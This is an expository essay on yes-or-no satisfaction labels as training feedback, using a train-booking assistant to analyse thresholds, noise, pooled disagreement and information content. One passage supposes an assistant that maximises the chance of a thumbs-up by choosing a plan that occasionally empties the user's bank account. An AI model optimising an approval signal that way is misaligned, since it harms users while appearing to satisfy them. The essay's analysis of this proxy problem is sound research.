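# Yes-or-no satisfaction signals as human feedback: what they lose and how far they carry over to complex tasks

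## What a yes-or-no satisfaction signal is

A binary satisfaction signal is a person's report of whether they are satisfied with a piece of work. The most familiar example is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply. Another is the "task done" mark that an observer enters after watching a robot clear a table. Machine-learning researchers call these recorded judgements labels. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists positive-or-negative marks on single responses among the most common ways to gather feedback once a model is in public use. Developers count the labels to see how well a system is doing, and they train on them so that the system produces more of the kind of work that people marked with a yes.

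### The setting

For example, a user asks an assistant with access to a web browser and a payment card to book a train that arrives before nine, costs under 40 pounds and has a reserved seat. The assistant searches the timetable, compares fares, picks a service, fills in a form and pays. It then displays a short confirmation, which the user reads before pressing thumbs up or thumbs down.

The user's request is the instruction, c. The trajectory, τ, is the full record of what the assistant observed and did, from the first search to the payment. The user sees only the confirmation, which is the user's observation, o. The button the user presses gives the label, y, which is 1 for satisfied and 0 for not satisfied. After reading the confirmation and before pressing the button, the user forms a judgement that nobody records. Researchers commonly assume that this judgement comes in degrees and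 that the user presses thumbs up once it reaches some threshold.

*Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for text generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, defines human feedback as a function h that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns feedback. In its simplest example, h takes one input and one output and returns 0 or 1. The train booking doesn't quite fit this formula, because the user judges the confirmation and never sees most of what the assistant did. A single function h also implies that everyone would give the same feedback on the same output. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since different people may contradict each other.

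It also matters which piece of work the label covers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google's developers, in which the thumbs appear under each reply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed feedback data from the chatbot Claude, in which the rating applies to the entire conversation. The thumb on the train booking likewise covers the whole task, giving one value for the search, the choice of train and the payment together.

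### From labels to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its next action based on everything it has done and observed so far. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but booking a train comes with no such number, because success depends on what the user wanted.

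In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward modelling, which fills this gap with a second learned model. The user judges some of the system's attempts, and the reward model learns to predict those judgements. The system then makes many more attempts, the reward model assigns each a number, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy toward attempts with higher numbers. The user keeps judging new attempts during this process, so the reward model and the policy learn at the same time. Reward modelling accepts several kinds of feedback, including scores, preferences and demonstrations.

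Where the feedback consists of yes-or-no labels, the reward model is a success classifier. It takes the instruction c together with the observation o or the trajectory τ and predicts y, usually as a probability. After training on a few thousand labelled bookings, such a classifier could score a new booking that no user has looked at. (Some training methods skip the separate model and adjust the policy from the labels directly.)

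Leike and colleagues had practical reasons for using a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts, in some cases weeks of real-time play for one Atari game, that no user could judge them all. A separate reward model also lets developers ask whether the reward is wrong or the policy is just bad at earning it. Finally, the user only has to evaluate the outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it, a problem known as credit assignment.

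The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Train booking seems to fit the second assumption, since reading a confirmation takes seconds and finding the right train takes much longer. Leike and colleagues mention an exception for tasks in which the system's own output is a yes or a no. Someone who cannot work out whether a contract is valid cannot judge the bare answer "yes" either. They propose requiring an explanation along with the answer, because people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can write one.

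### Signals that resemble the label

Many other signals are used in the same kind of training, and several of them also have exactly two values. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions. In their terms, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is evaluative (it assesses the work without giving instructions), explicit (the person gives it on purpose), absolute (it concerns one output alone) and binary. It also concerns something the person has observed, and it applies to a whole piece of work rather than to a particular feature. Other signals differ in at least one of these ways, as the train booking shows.

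| Signal | In the train example | Values | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction label | The user reads the confirmation and presses a thumb | Two | This user was satisfied with this booking, as far as the user could see it |
| Comparison | The user sees two possible bookings and picks one | Two | The chosen booking is the better of the pair |
| Graded rating | The user gives one to five stars | Five | A degree of approval on the user's own scale |
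| Automatic check | A program tests whether the fare is under 40 pounds | Two | One stated condition holds |
| Model's verdict | A language model reads the record and answers whether the seat is reserved | Two | The model's answer on that criterion was yes |
| Inferred satisfaction | The user closes the app without asking for a change | Two or more | The user acted as satisfied users often act |

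The comparison is the type of feedback most similar to the label and the easiest to confuse with it. Metz and colleagues class both as binary, and each answer carries at most one bit of information. But suppose one booking arrives at 9.20 and the other at 10.05, and the user would give either one a thumbs down. If forced to choose, the user still picks the 9.20. Lambert makes the same point about language models, where the chosen answer is better than the alternative shown but may still be wrong. Labels can reject both trains, but they cannot rank two acceptable ones, since both receive a yes.

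Comparisons have been used longer than yes-or-no signals to train large neural networks from human judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of trajectory segments. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences*, reports that teaching a backflip took 900 bits of feedback. Each bit recorded which of two behaviours a person judged better, so the figure doesn't show how many yes-or-no ratings the same backflip would need. Some comparisons also start with more than one bit of information. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface where raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary signal to train the reward model.

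A graded rating is absolute, like a yes-or-no label, but has more levels. Fernandes and colleagues class both good-or-bad judgements and five-star ratings as numerical feedback. They raise the same objection to both, that reducing a judgement to a single score can be hard and ill-defined for the person giving it, especially when the work is complex.

An automatic check evaluates each output without a person judging it. A unit test, for example, is a short program that runs a piece of code and reports pass or fail. Lambert's example is a prompt for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g, which a program can verify. Such checks are consistent, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down. A booking could pass checks on arrival time, fare and seat and still displease a user because it involves two changes.

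The word "satisfaction" causes some confusion because researchers also use it for verdicts that involve no user. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model produces a "binary satisfaction verdict" on one criterion from a rubric, which is a list of separate requirements. "Satisfaction" there means that the text meets the criterion. One of the paper's methods learns from criterion labels that came from another model, GPT-4o.

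*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared users' ratings of Microsoft's Bing Copilot with a language model's judgments of whether the assistant had completed the user's task. The data were 100,000 conversations in which the user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once. Across types of work activity, the completion rate and the share of positive ratings correlated at above 0.75. Because this is a correlation between averages, it shows that users are happier with the kinds of work the assistant completes more often, but it doesn't show how often the two judgments agree on a single conversation. Completion is also hard to judge. The paper cites a validation on a separate set of chats in which human raters agreed with one another only weakly (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

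Behaviour is an even less direct signal of satisfaction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models tuned for engagement, records a 1 for each user who engaged in a given period and a 0 for each who did not. That single bit may well reflect satisfaction, but people also return to a product out of habit or because their problem remains unsolved. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) tests for the risk of misreading behaviour by estimating a user's satisfaction with and without each behavioural signal, to find the signals whose misinterpretation would most distort the prediction.

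The user's next message is another source of satisfaction signals. Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of each developer's message, treating it as a verdict on the previous reply. About 7% of turns were rated negative and 1% positive. This gap probably reflects how people converse as much as the quality of the replies, since users have reason to correct a poor answer but often no need to comment on a good one. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a message with a clear tone. The two signals were associated, but 32 cases are too few to establish how far one could replace the other. Users may also complain for reasons other than a poor reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two of these, badly written prompts and refusals by the model.

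### Why designers choose it

Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes a moment and no particular skill. Metz and colleagues see a trade-off between ease and expressiveness, and they suggest that simple explicit feedback can be the right choice for tasks with a clearly defined end, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Open-ended work like writing a story benefits from richer feedback. Booking a train seems closer to loading the dishwasher, although it already has three requirements.

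A yes-or-no label also doesn't require a second output. This matters only modestly for a chatbot, which can write two replies and display both, but it matters more for an assistant that acts in the world. Comparing two finished bookings would require two purchases, one of which the user would have to cancel, whereas the user can give a single booking a thumbs up or down.

*KTO* (2024) introduced a method for training language models on single labels. It started from the idea that the volume of data could make up for a weaker signal, because binary feedback is "much more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect than preferences."

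Users volunteer yes-or-no feedback on only a small share of interactions. Nam and colleagues found thumbs on 0.6% of turns in Google's coding assistant. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found them on under 2% of the reports that its research assistants generated, and uses link clicks to measure success instead. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such feedback, along with earlier evidence that asking for it often can make users less satisfied. A large service still collects plenty, since a million turns at the coding assistant's rate would yield about 6,000 labels. But those labels come only from people who felt moved to respond, and Metz and colleagues suggest reading an optional thumb as a sign of a strongly positive or strongly negative reaction. Concerned about this selection,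 Tomlinson and colleagues ran most of their analysis on a random sample of conversations. Paid raters can be required to answer every time, but their labels cost more and they are usually judging work that somebody else asked for.

So the label is easy to collect, but a designer who relies on it needs to know what a person's judgement loses when it is reduced to one bit. A thumbs down on the train booking doesn't show whether the problem was the arrival time, the fare or the seat. The designer also needs to know whether what a system learns about satisfying people on tasks this small still applies when the work takes hundreds of steps, the instruction is unlike any in the training data, or the person sees only a fraction of the result.

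## What a yes or no leaves undetermined

The threshold model puts numbers on the unrecorded judgement behind a label. The user's latent satisfaction, u, is higher for better outcomes, and t is the threshold it has to reach. The user presses thumbs up when

u + ε ≥ t

and thumbs down otherwise. The extra term, ε, is noise. It stands for a passing mood, a misread line or anything else that makes the same person answer differently on different days. The developer observes none of these quantities, only the label.

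### Labels without noise

Suppose ε is always zero and t is 0.5. A user values four bookings at 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and −3, so presses up, up, down, down. Another user, who values them at 0.51, 40, 0.49 and −1,000, presses the same buttons. Any change to u that keeps each outcome on the same side of the threshold leaves every label unchanged.

So the labels sort bookings into two groups, but they don't show how far a booking lies from the threshold or which of two bookings in the same group the user prefers. Asking again doesn't help, because a user whose answers have no noise gives the same answer every time. A developer can infer more only by assuming something about u, for example that it is a weighted sum of fare, arrival time and number of changes.

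### What noise adds

Noise makes strength of preference visible, at least in principle, because the frequency of yes now varies with u. A booking just above the threshold gets an occasional thumbs down, while one far above it almost never does. Researchers often assume that the noise follows the logistic distribution, which gives an S-shaped curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − t)/s))

Here s is the typical size of the noise. With t at 0.5 and s at 0.1, a booking worth 0.6 gets a yes 73% of the time and a booking worth 0.9 gets one 98% of the time. A developer who knew those frequencies could calculate (u − t)/s, the distance from the threshold in units of noise, as the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the frequency of yes. The developer still couldn't find t and s separately, but could conclude that the better booking is four times as far above the threshold as the other. A user whose answers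 vary therefore reveals more about strength of preference than one who is perfectly consistent.

This calculation depends on knowing the shape of the curve. Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that methods for training language models on comparisons typically assume a particular shape, often the logistic one, and that a wrong assumption can bias the rewards they infer. If the developer assumes only that the curve rises and is the same for every outcome, the frequencies give the order of the outcomes but not the gaps between them, because any values of u that keep this order would produce the same frequencies under a suitably shaped curve.

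Comparisons provide a constraint that labels on single outputs lack. If a user compares three answers in pairs, the gap between the best and the worst must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Kallus shows that with a rich enough set of comparisons, this constraint determines the gaps up to a change of scale, even when the curve is unknown.

Even the order of outcomes is in doubt if the noise can differ from one outcome to the next. Economists have long known about this problem. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) call it a well-known but rarely stated fact that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without some assumption about the noise. A person may choose x over y more than half the time and still value y more on average if the noise is lopsided, so that x usually comes out slightly ahead but occasionally far behind. The paper also cites a dataset on risky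 choices in which the better-supported theory of decision-making depended on whether the analysts let the size of the noise vary.

### Two plans and two aims

The same lopsided pattern can arise from the work itself. Suppose the assistant can book trains in two ways. Plan A uses a reseller that nearly always finds an excellent seat at a low fare, but empties the user's bank account once in a hundred bookings. Plan B buys an ordinary ticket from the train company, and the train arrives slightly late two times in a hundred. The threshold is 0.5 and there is no noise.

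| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual outcome | u = 0.9, in 99% of cases | u = 0.6, in 98% of cases |
| Rare outcome | u = −100, in 1% of cases | u = 0.4, in 2% of cases |
| Chance of a yes | 99% | 98% |
| Expected u | −0.109 | 0.596 |

Plan A's expected value is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × (−100), and the rare outcome alone lowers it by one point. That outcome is recorded as a single no, the same label Plan B gets when a train is five minutes late.

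A system that maximises the chance of a yes therefore chooses Plan A, and a system that maximises expected u chooses Plan B. The two aims are easy to confuse because they agree whenever each plan has one certain outcome, as a higher u never means a lower chance of a yes. When outcomes vary, the aims can favour different plans, because the chance of a yes doesn't rise in a straight line with u. Below the threshold, that chance soon levels off near zero, so further losses in u barely reduce it.

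Pursuing the second aim by inferring u from noisy labels would take an impossibly large amount of data in this example. For Plan B to come out ahead, the developer has to establish that Plan A's rare outcome is worth less than −29.5. With logistic noise of size 0.1, an outcome that bad gets an accidental yes about once in 10^130 labels. No real dataset will contain one, and without one the data cannot distinguish a value of −100 from −2.

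Noise with a different shape would make the estimate feasible, but the result would depend on the form the developer assumes. Suppose the noise follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with far more extreme values. With the same size of 0.1, the emptied bank account gets a yes about once in 3,157 labels, which a large service could measure. A developer who knows the form recovers −100 and picks Plan B. A developer who assumes logistic noise reads the same frequency as a u of about −0.3, puts the expected values at 0.74 for Plan A and 0.61 for Plan B, and picks the wrong plan. If instead users hit the wrong button once in a thousand presses, every sufficiently bad outcome gets a yes at that rate, so the labels can't show whether it is worth −5 or −100.

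Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose replacing the missing assumption with response times, because people take longer over close decisions than over easy ones. If the user rarely chose y but did so very quickly, y may have been far better on those occasions, whereas slow choices of y suggest that it was only slightly better. They prove that if y's choices are slow enough relative to x's, the person must value x at least as much as y, whatever the shape of the noise. Their theorem concerns choices between two options, but a label resembles a choice between the work and a fixed standard. A user who finds an empty bank account presses thumbs down at once, while one whose train gets in at 9.05 may hesitate. On a real service, response times would also include the time spent reading the confirmation, so they would be a rougher guide than in a laboratory.

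### A threshold that moves

The label depends only on the difference between u and t, so a rise in the threshold looks the same as a fall in quality. With logistic noise of size 0.1 again, an assistant whose bookings are worth 0.6 to a user with a threshold of 0.5 gets a yes 73% of the time. A year later its bookings are worth 0.7, but the user has come to expect good service and the threshold has risen to 0.65. The share of yes falls to 62% even though the assistant has improved.

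Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, train a system to play Atari games partly from a person's good-or-bad labels. They let the label for the same action in the same game state change during training, because the person may come to expect something different from the system. But they don't estimate the shift, and their network learns from samples of all the labels, old and new. If expectations rose, the network would be learning from labels given under two different standards.

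The threshold may also follow the system's own recent performance. Leike and colleagues list several kinds of feedback, including feedback on an action's advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues used in 2017. The advantage is the total reward a system can expect after taking an action, minus what it can expect from its usual behaviour in the same situation. A person who gives this kind of feedback uses the system's current performance as the threshold. Booking a train that arrives at 8.55 then gets a yes if the assistant usually misses the nine o'clock deadline, but a no if it usually finds a train arriving at 8.30. Both labels make sense as advice on whether to do more of the same, but a system that treats the no as a rating of the booking itself will learn to avoid a train that arrives on time.

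Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the user judges both outputs at the same moment, so the same threshold applies to both and cancels out. A developer who has only yes-or-no labels could occasionally show users some old bookings again. If users say yes to a smaller share of these unchanged bookings than before, their threshold has probably risen.

### Silence and "not sure"

Most users press neither thumbs-up nor thumbs-down, and the threshold model, which has only two outcomes, doesn't account for them. They may be satisfied and see no reason to respond, or they may be annoyed and have already left. Some never read the confirmation, and others read it but couldn't decide.

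The satisfaction rate among users who respond can be far from the rate among all users. Suppose 8% of users press thumbs up, 6% press thumbs down and 86% do nothing, so that 57% of those who responded were satisfied. These figures would arise if 80% of all users were satisfied, and 10% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied ones pressed a button. They would also arise if only 40% were satisfied, and 20% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones pressed a button. About five in six of the silent users are satisfied in the first case, and fewer than two in five in the second. The developer cannot tell from the counts which case is real and has to learn about response habits in some other way, such as by asking a random sample of users and following up until nearly all of them reply.

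An interface can reduce the ambiguity by giving people more buttons. In Xiao and colleagues' system, a person watches recorded play of Bowling or Skiing and can mark a move as good or bad, choose "not sure", or skip the rest of the recording after giving enough feedback. The last two options separate two reasons for not rating a move, but training uses neither of them. They serve to save the person's time. The system beat a human expert's score at Bowling and matched one at Skiing, although it also received the games' own scores as a reward.

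Discarding "not sure" answers loses information. If the person saw everything and still couldn't decide, u is probably close to t, which is more than we would learn from a plain yes or no. If the person couldn't see what happened, the answer gives no information about u. A single "not sure" button doesn't distinguish these two cases, and neither does silence.

### When sixty per cent say yes

Services usually pool labels from many people and often don't record who gave which one. Leike and colleagues considered a single system serving a single user and set aside the question of how to combine different users' preferences, but pooled labels make that question unavoidable. Suppose many users see the same kind of booking, a cheap train with two changes, and 60% of them press thumbs up. At least three different populations would produce that figure.

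| Population | Two different users disagree | One user, asked twice, disagrees with their first answer | Would choose "can't say" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and says yes 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always say yes and 40% always say no | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always say yes and 80% have no view and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

A developer should treat these populations differently. For the wavering users, the developer should collect more data so that the noise averages out. The two fixed camps need different bookings, and the developer should perhaps ask the users with no view a different question. But the pooled labels are identical in all three cases, and so is the rate at which two different users disagree.

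Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous yes-or-no answers tell a developer nothing beyond the overall split about how much of the disagreement is permanent or how many people had no real view. For a 60–40 split, the share with no view could be anything from zero to 80%. Resolving this ambiguity takes two additions, because neither can measure both quantities. Asking some people the same question twice measures the permanent disagreement as a variance, with yes counted as 1 and no as −1. This variance is exactly twice the gap between the table's first two columns of percentages. Offering a "can't say" option measures the share without a view.

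Saravanan and colleagues state their theorems for forced choices between two outputs, but the algebra uses only the values of the answers, so it should also hold for satisfaction labels. Their tests used simulated data built to match the theory. With 512 anonymous answers per question but no repeated questions or "can't say" option, a rule for choosing between more averaging, personalising and asking again did little better than chance. It chose correctly and reliably in all three situations only when it had both repeats and "can't say" answers. The harder assumption to meet in practice is that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their stable views. People who remember pressing thumbs up will tend to press it again, which would make people who waver look like two groups with fixed, opposing views.

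*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related negative result. Without information about who gave which answer, no method in a broad statistical family that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate how much users differ in the strength of their preferences, even with more data of the same kind.

A developer might not care about the differences and want only the average, but Plan A shows that a yes or no can fail to reveal that too. If its percentages are shares of users instead of chances, 99% of users value a service at 0.9 and 1% value it at −100. The share of yes is still 99% and the average is still −0.109. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this literature by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the general condition for comparisons. Unless the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with how much better it is,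 two populations can give identical pooled answers but differ in average satisfaction, even with one question and two possible replies.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction can be lost this way. They assume that every user's utility lies between 0 and 1 and that the noise in comparisons is logistic. For any training method, they find the population on which it does worst and divide the best achievable average utility by the average the method delivers. When each user answers one comparison, no method can keep this ratio below roughly half of β, the inverse of the noise size. At a β of 5 the exact bound is about 2.5, so for any method there is some population that could have been two and a half times as satisfied on average. The bound grows as the noise shrinks, which fits the earlier point that noise carries information about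 strength. Because the bound describes the worst case, it doesn't show how much satisfaction a typical population loses.

Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated answers from the same person would recover that person's utilities up to a constant shift. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, find that a few repeats are enough if a developer only wants to rank several models by average utility. The number of repeats per user and task must grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages. Halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas it roughly quadruples the number needed by a simple averaging method that they also analyse.

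One of their methods shows how such a small number can be enough. The formula that turns frequencies into strengths fails on short runs, because it assigns an infinitely strong preference to a user who picks the same model four times out of four. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithms with sums of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, which gives that user a finite score of 2.08 in noise units. The small errors remaining in each user's score shrink rapidly with more repeats, so averaging over many users gives nearly the right answer.

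Two of their assumptions limit how far this applies to a real service. The developer must know the form and size of the noise, and all utilities must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out anything like the emptied bank account. Repeats are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao cite an early data set from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and those votes need not be repeats of the same question.

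*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, and that two comparisons per person, even on different questions, are enough to recover the entire spread of views in the population. This doesn't contradict the other results, because it relies on different assumptions. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's known features, and that the developer can ask about any combination of features. It also assumes that every person's weights have the same overall size, so nobody can care a hundred times more than anyone else.

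Ge and colleagues also show that one answer per person is enough to recover the whole spread of preferences if the question is whether one output is better than another by at least a fixed margin. This question has the same mathematical form as a satisfaction label, which is a yes when a weighted sum reaches a threshold. Under their assumptions, then, absolute labels could reveal more about a divided population than ordinary comparisons do. But the threshold has to be known and the same for everyone, and real thresholds differ between people and change over time.

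Other proposals collect slightly more information with each answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues argue that two-valued answers can mix the views of different groups so that they can't be separated again, and that three-valued answers may be needed. Halpern and colleagues report that asking people to pick the best of three outputs instead of two can also identify the population's preferences almost completely, given suitable assumptions about the population's structure. Apart from Ge and colleagues' result about the highest average, these positive results depend either on knowing which answers came from the same person or on asking a slightly richer question. People who train on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of chat replies usually have neither, although a service with user accounts could often link each user's ratings.

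### When "good enough" is enough

One could reasonably object that many tasks don't require knowing how strongly a user prefers one option to another. Any train that meets the user's three requirements will do, and whether it is worth 0.6 or 0.9 doesn't matter in practice. On this view, a yes-or-no label measures the right thing, and a system should try to get as many yeses as it can.

The objection holds if successes are about equally good and failures are also about equally bad. Latent satisfaction then has only two levels, and the chance of a yes is all the information needed to choose between plans. If Plan A's rare outcome were just another late train, its 99% chance of a yes would make it the better choice.

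In the example as given, only half of that condition can hold. If the user is indifferent among acceptable trains, so that every yes is worth 0.5, Plan A's expected value falls to −0.505 and Plan B's to 0.498. Ignoring differences among the good outcomes makes Plan A look worse, because its better seats no longer count in its favour. Plan A then comes out ahead only if its rare failure is worth more than 0.3, a mild disappointment. The verdict "good enough" is therefore a fair summary of the outcomes above the threshold, but it can hide large differences among those below it.

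Changing the threshold helps more than collecting further labels. If the developer asks whether anything went seriously wrong, so that only outcomes below −10 count as a failure, Plan A passes 99% of the time and Plan B passes every time, so one bit per booking now favours the right plan. But the developer can no longer distinguish Plan B from a plan that always books a train on the wrong day, which answers to the original question would have revealed immediately. A developer who can ask only one question has to know roughly where the large losses lie before choosing it.

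## How much information one label carries

A yes-or-no satisfaction label can carry at most one bit of information. It usually carries much less, depending on how predictable the answer is, how often people press the wrong button, and what the developer wants to learn from the label.

### Entropy and mutual information

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Rarer answers carry more, and an answer with probability p carries −log2 p bits. If an assistant satisfies its user 99% of the time, a thumbs up carries about 0.01 bits and a thumbs down carries 6.6. Entropy is the average over the two answers:

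H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no label is 1 bit when the chance of a yes is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 90% and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. Labels therefore carry less information as a system improves and yes becomes more common. If a coding assistant collects 6,000 labels from a million turns, they carry at most about 2,800 bits in total when 90% are yes, and about 485 bits when 99% are.

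In this formula, p is the probability the learner assigned to a yes just before seeing the label. Suppose half of the trains an assistant suggests arrive late, and users reject every late train and accept all the rest. A success classifier that already accounts for arrival times can predict every label, so it learns nothing from them, even though half of them are yes, which looks like the ideal split.

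Some of a label's unpredictability may also be noise. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about a quantity X from learning the label Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the entropy left in the label once X is known. For example, suppose two equally common kinds of booking are worth 0.6 and 0.4 to the user, the threshold is 0.5, and the noise is logistic with scale 0.1. Half of all labels are yes, so each label has one bit of entropy. The better kind gets a yes 73% of the time and the worse kind 27%, so 0.84 bits of entropy remain once the kind of booking is known. The label therefore carries 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits of information about the kind of booking.

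A yes-or-no label can carry far less than one bit. For example, an assistant might be following Plan A, which occasionally empties the user's bank account and gets a yes 99% of the time, or the ordinary Plan B, which gets a yes 98% of the time. If a developer considers the plans equally likely, one label carries 0.0012 bits about which one the assistant is following. Identifying the plan would take at least 800 labels.

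### Errors and inattention

If users press the wrong button on a random 20% of bookings, the noise accounts for H(0.2), or 0.72 bits, of each label's entropy. That leaves at most 0.28 bits of information about the true verdict, a maximum reached only when half of the true verdicts are yes. If users are really satisfied with 90% of bookings, the same error rate lowers the observed share of yes to 74%. The entropy of the label rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits, but its information about the true verdict falls from 0.47 to 0.10 bits.

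A similar problem arises when people hardly look at the work. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies comparisons in which the rater's attention multiplies the real difference in value by a factor β. When β is zero, the rater is equally likely to choose either output, so the answer has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about which output is better. An even split of answers can therefore mean that two outputs are nearly equal or that the raters missed a large difference between them.

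When β, the measure of a rater's attention, is small, the information in each answer is roughly proportional to β². Xing derives the minimum number of answers needed to decide which of two outputs is better with at most a 5% chance of error. If raters pick the better output 52.5% of the time, the minimum is 324. Halving their attention lowers that rate to about 51.2% and raises the minimum to 1,296. So getting users to read a confirmation properly could help more than collecting three times as many labels from users who only glance at it.

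### What the yes-or-no cut throws away

A developer may want to estimate a quantity, such as how much a certain kind of booking is worth to a user, and for this purpose statisticians use Fisher information. It measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the unknown quantity changes. For an unknown u it is the average value of

(∂ log P(data | u) / ∂u)²

The inverse of the Fisher information is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of u can have after one observation. Fisher information adds up across independent observations, so if each observation carries half as much, you need twice as many for the same precision.

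Imagine that the user could report the noisy inner judgement, x = u + ε, as an exact number. If the noise ε is Gaussian (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation σ, each such reading has Fisher information 1/σ². The user instead presses thumbs up whenever x reaches t. Write z for (u − t)/σ, the distance from the threshold in standard deviations. The chance of a yes is then p = Φ(z), where Φ is the area under the bell curve up to z. A small rise in u raises this chance at the rate φ(z)/σ, where φ is the height of the curve. The Fisher information of a yes-or-no outcome is the square of that rate divided by p(1 − p):

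J(label) = φ(z)² / (σ² p(1 − p))

Dividing by 1/σ² gives the share of information that the label keeps, φ(z)² / (p(1 − p)). At the threshold, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the share is 2/π, or about 64%. At two standard deviations above the threshold, φ is 0.054 and p is 0.977, so the share is about 13%.

| Distance from the threshold | Chance of a yes | Share of Fisher information kept | Labels needed to match 100 exact readings |
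|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% | 763 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 6,864 |

Near the threshold, the label is a good substitute for the exact number because noise already blurs most of the detail the label would discard. The loss becomes severe further away. With a threshold of 0.5 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a label keeps 44% of the information for a booking worth 0.6 but only about 0.06% for one worth 0.9. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings therefore work reasonably well for finding out whether a service is just acceptable, but very poorly for measuring how good an excellent service is.

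These percentages assume that the developer knows the threshold and the size of the noise, which cannot be determined from the labels alone. They also depend on the shape of the noise. For logistic noise of size s, Xing's formula with β = 1/s gives the information in a label as p(1 − p)/s². An exact reading carries 1/(3s²), so a label carries at most 75% as much information as an exact reading, instead of 64%.

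### How much real ratings carry

People cannot report an inner judgement as an exact number, so a yes-or-no label should be compared with the rating scales they actually use. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) estimated how much information film ratings carry about users' preferences. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so the researchers compared two ratings that the same user gave to the same film at different times. If only the preference connects the two ratings, one rating cannot carry more information about the other than it carries about the preference, a result known as the data-processing inequality. The mutual information between the two ratings is therefore a lower bound on the information that one rating carries about the preference.

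| Scale | Most it could carry | Estimated lower bound per rating | Estimate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 bit | 0.423 bits | 0.108 bits |
| 6 points | 2.58 bits | 0.825 bits | not given |
| 10 points | 3.32 bits | 0.813 bits | 0.188 bits |

Moving from a two-point scale to a six-point scale roughly doubled the measured information, but going up to ten points added nothing, apparently because users were not consistent enough to use the extra levels.

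Since these are lower bounds, the real amounts may be higher. In the simplest model, each user either likes or dislikes a film, half of the opinions are likes, and every rating has the same chance of error. In that model, 0.423 bits of information between two ratings corresponds to errors in about 7% of ratings and to 0.62 bits about the preference. The bound does not hold if its assumptions are false. Users who remember and repeat their first rating make the two ratings agree more than the preference alone would, while changes in taste make them agree less. Kluver and colleagues took the ratings from an earlier study by other researchers. They outlined an experiment that would assign users to different scales, but had not run it.

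The figures per second combine that study with a separate one. Sparling and Sen, in *Rating*, timed 348 people in an online survey. Participants took 3.91 seconds per film with thumbs, 4.09 with five stars and 5.13 with a 100-point slider. Dividing 0.423 bits by 3.91 seconds gives the 0.108 bits per second in the table. Sparling and Sen didn't time a ten-point scale, but the 0.188 for that scale implies about 4.3 seconds, which falls between their times for stars and the slider. The combined figures are rough, but a ten-point rating would have to take about 7.5 seconds for thumbs to match it in bits per second.

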